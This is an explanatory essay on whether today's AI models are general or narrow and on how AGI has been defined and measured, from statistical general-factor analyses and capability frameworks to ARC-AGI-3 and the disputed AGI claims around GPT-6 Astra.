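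A sceptic can still argue that mathematics is the best possible case for a specialist. Lean can check proofs without human help, so developers can train a model on them by the same trial and error that worked for AlphaZero. On this view, the companies have built a mathematics specialist inside a chatbot. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* similarly conjectures that the intelligence such a proof requires may not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Alpöge also used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't test how well that version does everything else. Answering the sceptic requires evidence from many models on many kinds of task.

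### How statistics can test for breadth

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, which he called $g$, explained the pattern. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

The invented scores below show how it works. Each group has five models, which score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on every test. The groups differ only in which model got which score.

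| Model | Law | Coding | Physics | | Model | Law | Coding | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 40 | | V | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 50 | | W | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | | X | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 80 | | Y | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 70 | | Z | 80 | 50 | 40 |

A model's law score predicts its other scores well in the group on the left but hardly predicts them at all in the group on the right, where Z has the highest law score and the lowest physics score. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The three correlations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for A to E, and 0, −0.3 and −0.1 for V to Z.

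The next step is to find the single weighted average of the tests that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Its share of the variation is

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of tests and $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, a measure of how much variation lies along that one direction. For A to E, $\lambda_1$ is 2.73, so one number per model captures 2.73/3, or 91%, of the variation. For V to Z the share is 44%, and with three tests it can never fall below a third.

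In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied this method to language models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One component explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40–60% in human test batteries. Krakauer reports that an earlier study of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, by Ilić and Gignac (2024), found about 66%.

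Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, relies on the same regularity for its Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a single capability number, $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty, $D$, and a steepness, $\alpha$. It then chooses the values that bring

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

as close as possible to the real scores. One number per model would fit badly if the leading models were specialists in different fields. But the index assumes a single scale from the start, so it can't reveal a second one, and a high overall number can hide a serious weakness.

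### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer thinks the general factor has peaked and models are now becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from the middle of 2024, and 64% among four released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. He warns that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

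The general factor can also shrink even if no model has become more specialised. Models released close together, with scores near the top of the scale, differ little in overall ability, so the differences that remain are mostly quirks and noise. A group of equally strong all-rounders would show almost no general factor, because the method measures how models differ and doesn't directly measure how much each can do.

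Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the five-benchmark scores and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But most of that average results from the subtraction itself. When the factor weights all the tests about equally, as it does here, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that does better than the factor predicts on one test must do worse on others. With $K$ tests of similar spread, this forces an average correlation of about $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.25 for five tests. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science (+0.59) and programming with school arithmetic (+0.53), so models do seem to have modest strengths and weaknesses around a high common level.

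### The shared-data objection

Scores on different tests can rise together without any general ability behind them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping samples of many small, separate skills. This explanation may well apply to language models, because their developers train them on much the same internet text. A company that doubles its training data adds more law, code and physics at once, and the model could then improve at all three by learning each separately. Developers also tune their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which could raise those scores together too.

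Krakauer tested one version of this worry, that newer models are better at everything. He removed the trend over time from each benchmark, and the general factor still explained 77% of the variance. This doesn't rule out shared data as an explanation, because if two models were released in the same month, the one trained on more text could still score higher on every test. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general achievement". They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge, though they studied models that predate those trained to reason at length.

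A model that learned law, code and physics separately can still do all three, so the objection does little to show that models are limited to a few tasks. How the model learned them matters when a task isn't in anyone's training data, because a model with a general ability should cope with it, while one that has only absorbed many skills might not.

### The jagged profile

Today's general-purpose models can do many kinds of task, but their abilities are uneven. Researchers call a model's profile jagged when it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find easy. Memory is the best-documented weakness. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which models lose track of earlier information as new material fills the limited text they can consider at once. Other studies in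 the survey found that models often fail to change a conclusion when new evidence undermines it, or change one belief without updating related ones. A person who hears that a meeting has moved from Wednesday to Thursday usually realises that Wednesday is now free.

The survey covers several years of work, much of it on models that companies have since replaced, so it shows what kinds of weakness models have better than how serious those weaknesses are now. GPT-6 Astra provides a more recent sign of the memory problem. Its much higher score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles came with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, whereas people can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without outside help.

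The system that found the Riemann proof also had uneven abilities, because it didn't produce an explanation that mathematicians could read. The written version ran to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), while Masullo's draft took fewer than 1,000. Good mathematicians usually explain an argument more easily than they find it. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Claude, since Alpöge admitted that he had let the proof get so long partly as a joke, and Sernau produced a much shorter version within days, also with Claude's help.

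### Where specialists are still ahead

Chess engines, protein-structure predictors and weather models still beat general-purpose models at the tasks they were built for. The format of the work seems to explain much of this gap. A chess engine can search millions of positions in the time a language model, reasoning in words, takes to consider very few. A protein's shape is a list of positions for thousands of atoms, and a weather forecast is a grid of numbers covering the planet. The text that language models learn from contains little of that information. Mathematicians, lawyers and programmers, by contrast, write their reasoning down, so general-purpose models have advanced fastest in fields where people had already put the work into words or code.

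A model can be general even if a specialist program outperforms it, just as a family doctor is a generalist despite knowing less about hearts than a cardiologist. The comparison also depends on whether the model may use tools, because an agent that can run programs can start Stockfish and play its moves. Some people would say that the agent now plays superhuman chess, and others that only Stockfish does. The Riemann proof raises the same question of whether to credit the model or its tools. Lean's kernel is about as narrow as a program can be, and without it nobody would have had good reason to believe 17 million lines of machine-written argument.

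### Two meanings of "narrow"

If "narrow" means limited to a small family of tasks, today's leading models are not narrow. One model can write software, discuss a contract and work on open problems in mathematics. Statistically, models appear to differ mainly in overall ability. This conclusion covers cognitive tasks, not driving or housework.

"Narrow" can also mean limited in learning new things, and here the sceptic has a better case. Training sets the numbers inside a model, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A model can learn a new rule from its instructions and apply it, but it loses the rule once that text is removed. Developers can give the model stored notes to consult later. Akinrele and colleagues object that such memory stays outside the model and doesn't become part of a continuously developing state of mind. It isn't clear that this matters in practice, since a forgetful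 person who keeps good notes can do many jobs.

New mathematical results are ambiguous evidence about learning. Hindustan Times reported that Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, found that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combined many ideas that people had toyed with but hadn't had the courage or foresight to put together, while the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance. The models produced arguments that nobody had written before, so they weren't simply repeating their training data, but they had already had an enormous amount of practice in mathematics. A more telling test would be to put a model in an unfamiliar job for six months, without retraining it, and see whether it improved as much as a new employee would.

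## How AGI has been defined and measured

One existing definition of human-level AI comes close to putting a machine into a job and watching how it does. Others are based on which mental abilities a system has or how well it learns. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts the leading proposals by what each one treats as an achievement, and argues that they don't all estimate the same quantity. Better evidence about an AI system won't settle a disagreement between someone who is counting jobs and someone who is counting abilities, because they are measuring different things.

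### Counting jobs

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed the employment test in 2005. The tester lists the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay and works out what fraction of them machines can do acceptably. AI reaches human level when that fraction is one. The test requires no theory of intelligence, and it shows partial progress. But one general machine would get the same score as ten thousand specialized machines that cover the list between them, which is the arrangement Drexler proposed. Nilsson hoped that researchers would build systems that could learn any of these jobs from a teacher, but a system could pass his test without that ability.

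OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing every action. Because the definition covers only "most" work, a machine that outperformed humans at 60% of paid work and was useless at the rest would meet it but fail Nilsson's test. A machine that did every job just well enough to keep it would pass Nilsson's test but fail OpenAI's, which requires outperforming humans.

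Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" work also depends on how work is counted. Suppose an economy has 60 drivers and care workers who earn £20,000 each and 40 office workers who earn £60,000 each. A system that outperforms all the office workers but can't do the driving or care work covers 40% of the jobs and two-thirds of the wages. It would count as AGI if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by jobs.

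Wages also change once machines take over a job. Thousands of people used to earn a living connecting telephone calls by hand, and almost nobody does now, so that work hardly counts as economically valuable any more. If the same happens to each kind of work that machines take over, a test based on current wages could keep showing that people do most of the valuable work. A fair test would have to fix the list of jobs at some date, and the charter doesn't give a date.

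Even with a fixed list, the evidence would arrive slowly. Aguilera Briones treats economic definitions as impossible to apply until there are data on machines replacing workers. Those data depend on prices, laws and habits as well as on what the machines can do. For example, a system that could teach a primary school class well would not affect employment figures if the law required a human teacher.

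Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition of AGI that a court could apply, because some of Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. According to a leaked agreement that Hanna and Bender cite, the companies defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profit, but it has little to do with generality. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The measure would also exclude a system that could do any human job if its owner gave it away. When the companies revised their agreement in October 2025, they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This prevents OpenAI from deciding alone, but the panel still needs a definition.

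### Levels of performance and breadth

DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, rates breadth and performance separately. Breadth is either narrow or general, and performance is relative to skilled adults. The examples are the ones that Morris and colleagues gave at the time:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
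| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

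The evaluator uses a system's results on a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, to place it in a cell of this table. Aguilera Briones notes that what most people used to mean by AGI corresponds to the "competent" level of the general column.

A general system reaches a level if it performs that well on most of the tasks. The rating of a system with uneven abilities therefore depends on its middling results, and its best results hardly affect it. The rating also depends on which tasks the evaluator includes. A system that handles only text well is rated competent if 60 of 100 tasks involve text, but not if 40 do. *Levels of AGI* left the list of tasks for later work.

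### DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026 the company published a partial answer, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties that psychology and neuroscience suggest are important for intelligent behaviour. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

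In the test, evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers have never seen. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues don't say what profile would qualify a system as AGI.

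One of the possible profiles they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties, which they interpret as matching at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the half differs from one faculty to the next. If people's scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, each person's scores behave like ten independent random draws with one shared draw subtracted from all of them. All ten scores are below the median only if the shared draw is the highest of the eleven, which happens for one person in eleven. A system at exactly the median on every faculty would therefore beat only one person in eleven on all ten, and the other ten people would each be better than it at something. If the system were instead at the 99th percentile on every faculty, at most 1% of people would beat it on any given one, so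 at most 10% would beat it on at least one.

The framework was published without real scores, and its three example profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks inadequate, partly because many of the good ones are public and models may have trained on the answers. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

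Burnell and colleagues chose to test the whole system, including any tools built into it, because developers often don't disclose the parts and it may be impossible to separate them. They admit that this is awkward, because a model then counts as more intelligent when somebody writes better software around it, much as if a person counted as more intelligent for picking up a calculator.

### The ten-ability score

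Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus, went further and produced a single number. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They identify these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from a century of test results and that most major intelligence tests now follow.

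The score gives ten abilities 10 points each. Evaluators divide each ability into smaller skills, test those with questions like the ones psychologists give to people, and add up the points. A total of 100 means AGI. These are the published results for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025):

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
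| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding hidden rules; adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Holding sounds and images in mind |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Making things up |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; searching a scene |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music and separate speech sounds |
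| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5's row adds up to 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3).

Hendrycks and colleagues left movement and touch out of their definition because they wanted to test the mind itself, not how well its limbs and sense organs work. A robot with poor physical skills could therefore still get full marks. The definition does include sight and hearing. Visual and auditory processing are worth 20 points, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory involve images, sounds or links between different kinds of input, so a system that handled only text could not score more than 72. The definition thus supports part of the forecast's claim about integrated senses but does not require a body.

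In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examine the missing points more closely. Khoja is one of the 33. They argue that some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of vision. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words than when shown the pictures. Enlarging logic puzzles drawn on a grid, without changing the logic, also made models do much worse, though a person would hardly notice the change. Vision was improving quickly, however. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of these gaps, but they thought long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough.

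### Other ways of combining the ten abilities

GPT-5's total of 57 depends on the choice to add up the scores for each ability, which lets ten points for mathematics make up for none in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory, which would amount to a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores for each ability as percentages, the family is

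$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When $p = 1$, the combined score is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls towards 0, the combined score approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

For GPT-5 the ten percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The ordinary average is 57%. The geometric mean is

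$$\sqrt[10]{90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30} = 0$$

The minimum is also 0. GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4 by either measure, although its ordinary total was 30 points higher.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 rather than 0 because he replaces the zero score with a floor of one millionth of full marks. He also used a slightly earlier set of scores, which added up to 58%. With the published scores, the same floor gives 15%, a floor of one billionth gives 8%, and a floor of one hundredth gives 39%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to choose between these floors, so the result reflects the choice of floor more than the model's ability.

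His preferred measure averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He supports it by noting that versions of GPT-5 had scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. But there is no reason to expect a score on one puzzle set to be on the same scale as an average over ten abilities, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different formula.

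His underlying objection, that one failure can ruin a whole system, is more convincing, and a human case helps to test it. Henry Molaison, whom psychologists studied for decades as "H.M.", lost the ability to form lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. His IQ stayed above average, and he could hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he needed care for the rest of his life. The minimum would give him a score close to 0 because of his memory, and a profoundly deaf person a similar score because of auditory processing, yet few people would accept that either lacked general intelligence. The ordinary average would barely reflect how much Molaison had lost. No formula in the family suits both cases, because deafness leaves a person able to do most jobs and amnesia doesn't. A better rule would have to weigh each ability by how much other tasks depend on it.

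The memory score also depends on whether the test covers only the model or also the software around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model relies on long inputs or a searchable store of documents because it can't learn permanently. Under DeepMind's approach, which tests the whole system, a model with a good set of notes might legitimately earn many of the same points. The treatment of stored notes could therefore change the total score by up to 10 points out of 100.

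No one seems to have published scores for 2026 models. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% figure describes a model from August 2025, so it is out of date as a measure of how far AI still is from AGI.

### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. They described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

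$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses each action from everything the agent has seen so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to actions and gives rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
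- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose three environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, so that their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist agent that masters the simplest and fails completely in the other two scores 0.125, while an agent that earns half the available reward in all three scores about 0.079. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, so a real specialist would have a smaller advantage, but the simple environments still have by far the largest individual weights.

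The formula makes the idea of generality precise without requiring an agent to have eyes, hands or a human upbringing. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find $K$ for every environment. Researchers can only approximate the sum by sampling simple environments. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this makes the measure entirely subjective. Most environments in $E$ are also nothing like the real world, so an agent could in principle do well in a vast number of abstract games and still be unable to help with a practical task such as a tax return.

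### Learning efficiently

François Chollet's objection to most tests is that they measure skill, and developers can buy skill with enough practice. His definition of 2019 measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, it looks like this:

$$I \approx \underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\theta_T \times GD_T}{P_T + E_T}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a task from a chosen range, and $\theta_T$ is the skill level the system reaches in it. $GD_T$, the generalisation difficulty, is larger when the test situations differ more from the ones the system practised on. $P_T$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and $E_T$ is the experience it gained while learning. AlphaZero reached a very high $\theta_T$ in chess, but its 44 million practice games make $E_T$ enormous. A child who learns to play decently in a few hundred games might score higher on this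 measure.

The terms in the denominator are the hardest to measure. A language model has been trained on trillions of words before it is given a new task, and nobody knows how much of that text is relevant. People also start with knowledge, some of it from evolution. Chollet's formula relies on the same kind of uncomputable program length as Legg and Hutter's, so he also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, which is supposed to give every solver roughly the same $P_T$. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

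### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still grids of earlier versions with 135 small games that come without instructions. Developers can see only some of the games, and people can solve essentially all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scores systems on whether they succeed and how many actions they need. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as isolating abstract reasoning and says that real work requires the same planning and adaptation.

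ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and the leading models did very badly at first. A blog post by ddxgz, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, relays the foundation's spring scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the standard harness lets the model keep notes it chooses to write, while the adapter also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so they still fit. The best standard result used the maximum reasoning setting and the best adapter result used a lower one, so a higher reasoning setting can't explain the adapter's higher score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, with the adapter, Astra needed fewer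 actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, because rival developers can't use the adapter. The higher score is more relevant to what Astra can do in a product that retains its own reasoning. The gain from the spring scores to 99.9% can't all be credited to the model. But even on the standard harness, scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% within months, on games that Astra had to work out for itself. Ilić and Gignac had found little sign that earlier models could reason without relying on stored knowledge, and this result is substantial evidence that newer ones can to some extent.

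ARC-AGI-3 still covers only part of Chollet's formula. It counts actions in the game, which belong to $E_T$, but not a model's prior knowledge or the computing it uses between moves. A person who thinks for a minute and a system that generates a hundred pages of reasoning get the same credit for the same move. ARC Prize also says that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. In an office, colleagues change their minds and there are no fixed rules of that kind.

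### Whether people are general

Some critics see a more basic problem than the faults of particular tests. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) objects to using "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and the company replies that most people would too.

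Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet this definition, since narrow programs can already estimate someone's age and sex from a photograph of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing, and he doubts that anyone could learn to do these things unaided. He also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun in which a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and reconnects its roughly one million fibres to the brain in a random order. The brain would receive the same information, but LeCun argues that it would never learn to see as well, even if the operation took place in infancy. Human vision depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene.

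Yampolskiy's examples show that people can't learn everything, but his stronger conclusions come from how he defines AGI. If AGI means the ability to learn whatever any agent can learn, then nothing can exceed it, so he equates AGI with superintelligence. AGI in this sense may well be distant, and a machine that could do every human job would not qualify. Almost nobody who forecasts AGI uses the term this way. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, avoids the problem by limiting "general" to the range of tasks within human experience, and admits that this is general only in a limited sense.

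### Whether "human-level" has a fixed meaning

Restricting AGI to human tasks brings in a different difficulty. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human" isn't a fixed standard. People differ in education, culture and tools, and no official list says which tasks to include or how long anyone gets to finish them. In his notation, a system's generality is

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A; B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

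$A$ is the system and $B$ is its budget of time, memory, computing and tools. $\mu$ is now a mix of tasks, meaning how often each task $\tau$ comes up. $\Pi$ is the system's score on a task, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same form but fixes one particular mix. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI that don't specify a mix are undefined, and so neither true nor false. That applies to both "AGI is decades away" and "AGI is here".

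Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 10% of household tasks, and the pass mark on a test of both is 80%. The system passes with an average of 86.5% if nine in ten of the tasks are office tasks, but fails with 52.5% if only half are. An employer could reasonably describe human life with the first mix, and a parent with the second.

Majumdar also claims to prove that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality. With the average above, this can happen only to a system already very close to the pass mark. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the tasks from one kind to another changes the average by at most 0.01. The danger is greater when the proportions stay the same but each task changes slightly in a way the system can't handle. KataGo lost in this way to a player who surrounded its stones in an unusual pattern.

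He also shows that no procedure can correctly certify, for every possible program, whether it is an AGI. This follows from a classic computer science theorem, which rules out such a procedure for nearly all questions about a program's behavior, including whether it sorts lists correctly. Programmers still write sorting programs, prove some of them correct and test the others. Likewise, researchers can test one system on a large sample of tasks and report how uncertain the answer is.

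### Whose interests the definitions serve

Hanna and Bender object on political grounds, arguing that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement around them. Their examples include the $100 billion profit measure and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They say the vagueness is useful to the companies because talk of AGI encourages people to believe that a program that predicts words can fix homelessness or the climate, and helps to justify public spending and lighter regulation. They cite Stargate, a huge data-centre project that Donald Trump announced in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed that year.

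Some of the companies' own behaviour supports them. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed AGI as "very poorly defined" and, at best, an unimportant marketing phrase. At the launch, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

People can use a term carefully even when some have a motive to use it loosely. Aguilera Briones argues, more fairly, that profiting from a definition doesn't make it false but does give outsiders a reason to check it. Food companies have an interest in what counts as "low fat", so regulators set the threshold themselves. Several of the 33 people behind the ten-ability score work for universities and have no obvious stake in a high number. DeepMind does have a stake, and its framework calls for independent auditors to check the tasks and the results.

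A company raising money gains from announcing that AGI is near, while one facing strict rules for AGI would gain from denying that it has built any.

### What a vague term is still good for

A survey about twenty years ago found more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, critics mostly accepted what the model had done but disputed whether this was a sign of AGI. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People use these words partly as praise, so they keep disagreeing about how to apply them even when they know all the facts.

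A term can be useful even when its definition is disputed. Political scientists disagree about how to define democracy, but they agree that Norway is a democracy and North Korea isn't, and they publish indices whose components anyone can inspect. AGI also has clear cases. A chess engine isn't AGI, and a machine that could do everything any person can do, mental or physical, would be AGI under nearly every definition, though not Yampolskiy's. In 2007 every existing system was clearly not AGI, so the term's vagueness did little harm. The leading models of 2026 are disputed cases, and whether they count as AGI depends on the definition used.

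The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended explication, which means replacing the vague everyday meaning of a word with a more exact one for a particular purpose. Zoologists did this with "fish", which once covered whales. They excluded whales because the narrower meaning was more useful for describing animals, and they didn't have to discover what "fish" had really meant all along. In the same way, people who care about unemployment can use a definition of AGI based on jobs, and researchers who want to know what a model lacks can use one based on a profile of abilities.

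Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what help they may use. Majumdar's formula includes nearly the same items, so his argument can also serve as a guide to making a claim about AGI meaningful. The ten-ability score specifies most of these items, including the tasks and their weights, a well-educated adult as the comparison, and the pass mark. It is vaguer about tools and notes, which leads to the dispute over memory.

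Aguilera Briones used several families of definition to test the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Given evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The ten-ability score and Chollet's approach did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so other evaluators might reach different results. But the exercise shows that a careful speaker can say exactly which claims are true, even though the meaning of "AGI" remains unsettled.

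## One model, several definitions, different verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said at the press briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years and noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Whether they were right depends on which definition a reader uses.

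### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman hedged his claim by leaving it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he also told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he guessed that the model to cross most people's threshold would be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. In the same interview, he praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that people could run, but he didn't name such a test for Astra.

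He had come closer to naming one earlier in the year. R&D World quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80% there", and that AGI would still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. That standard is loose, but it can be compared with test results.

Huang had already declared AGI achieved once that year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI in this sense had been achieved, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value, according to Fortune. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. When he declared AGI again in September, he gave no definition.

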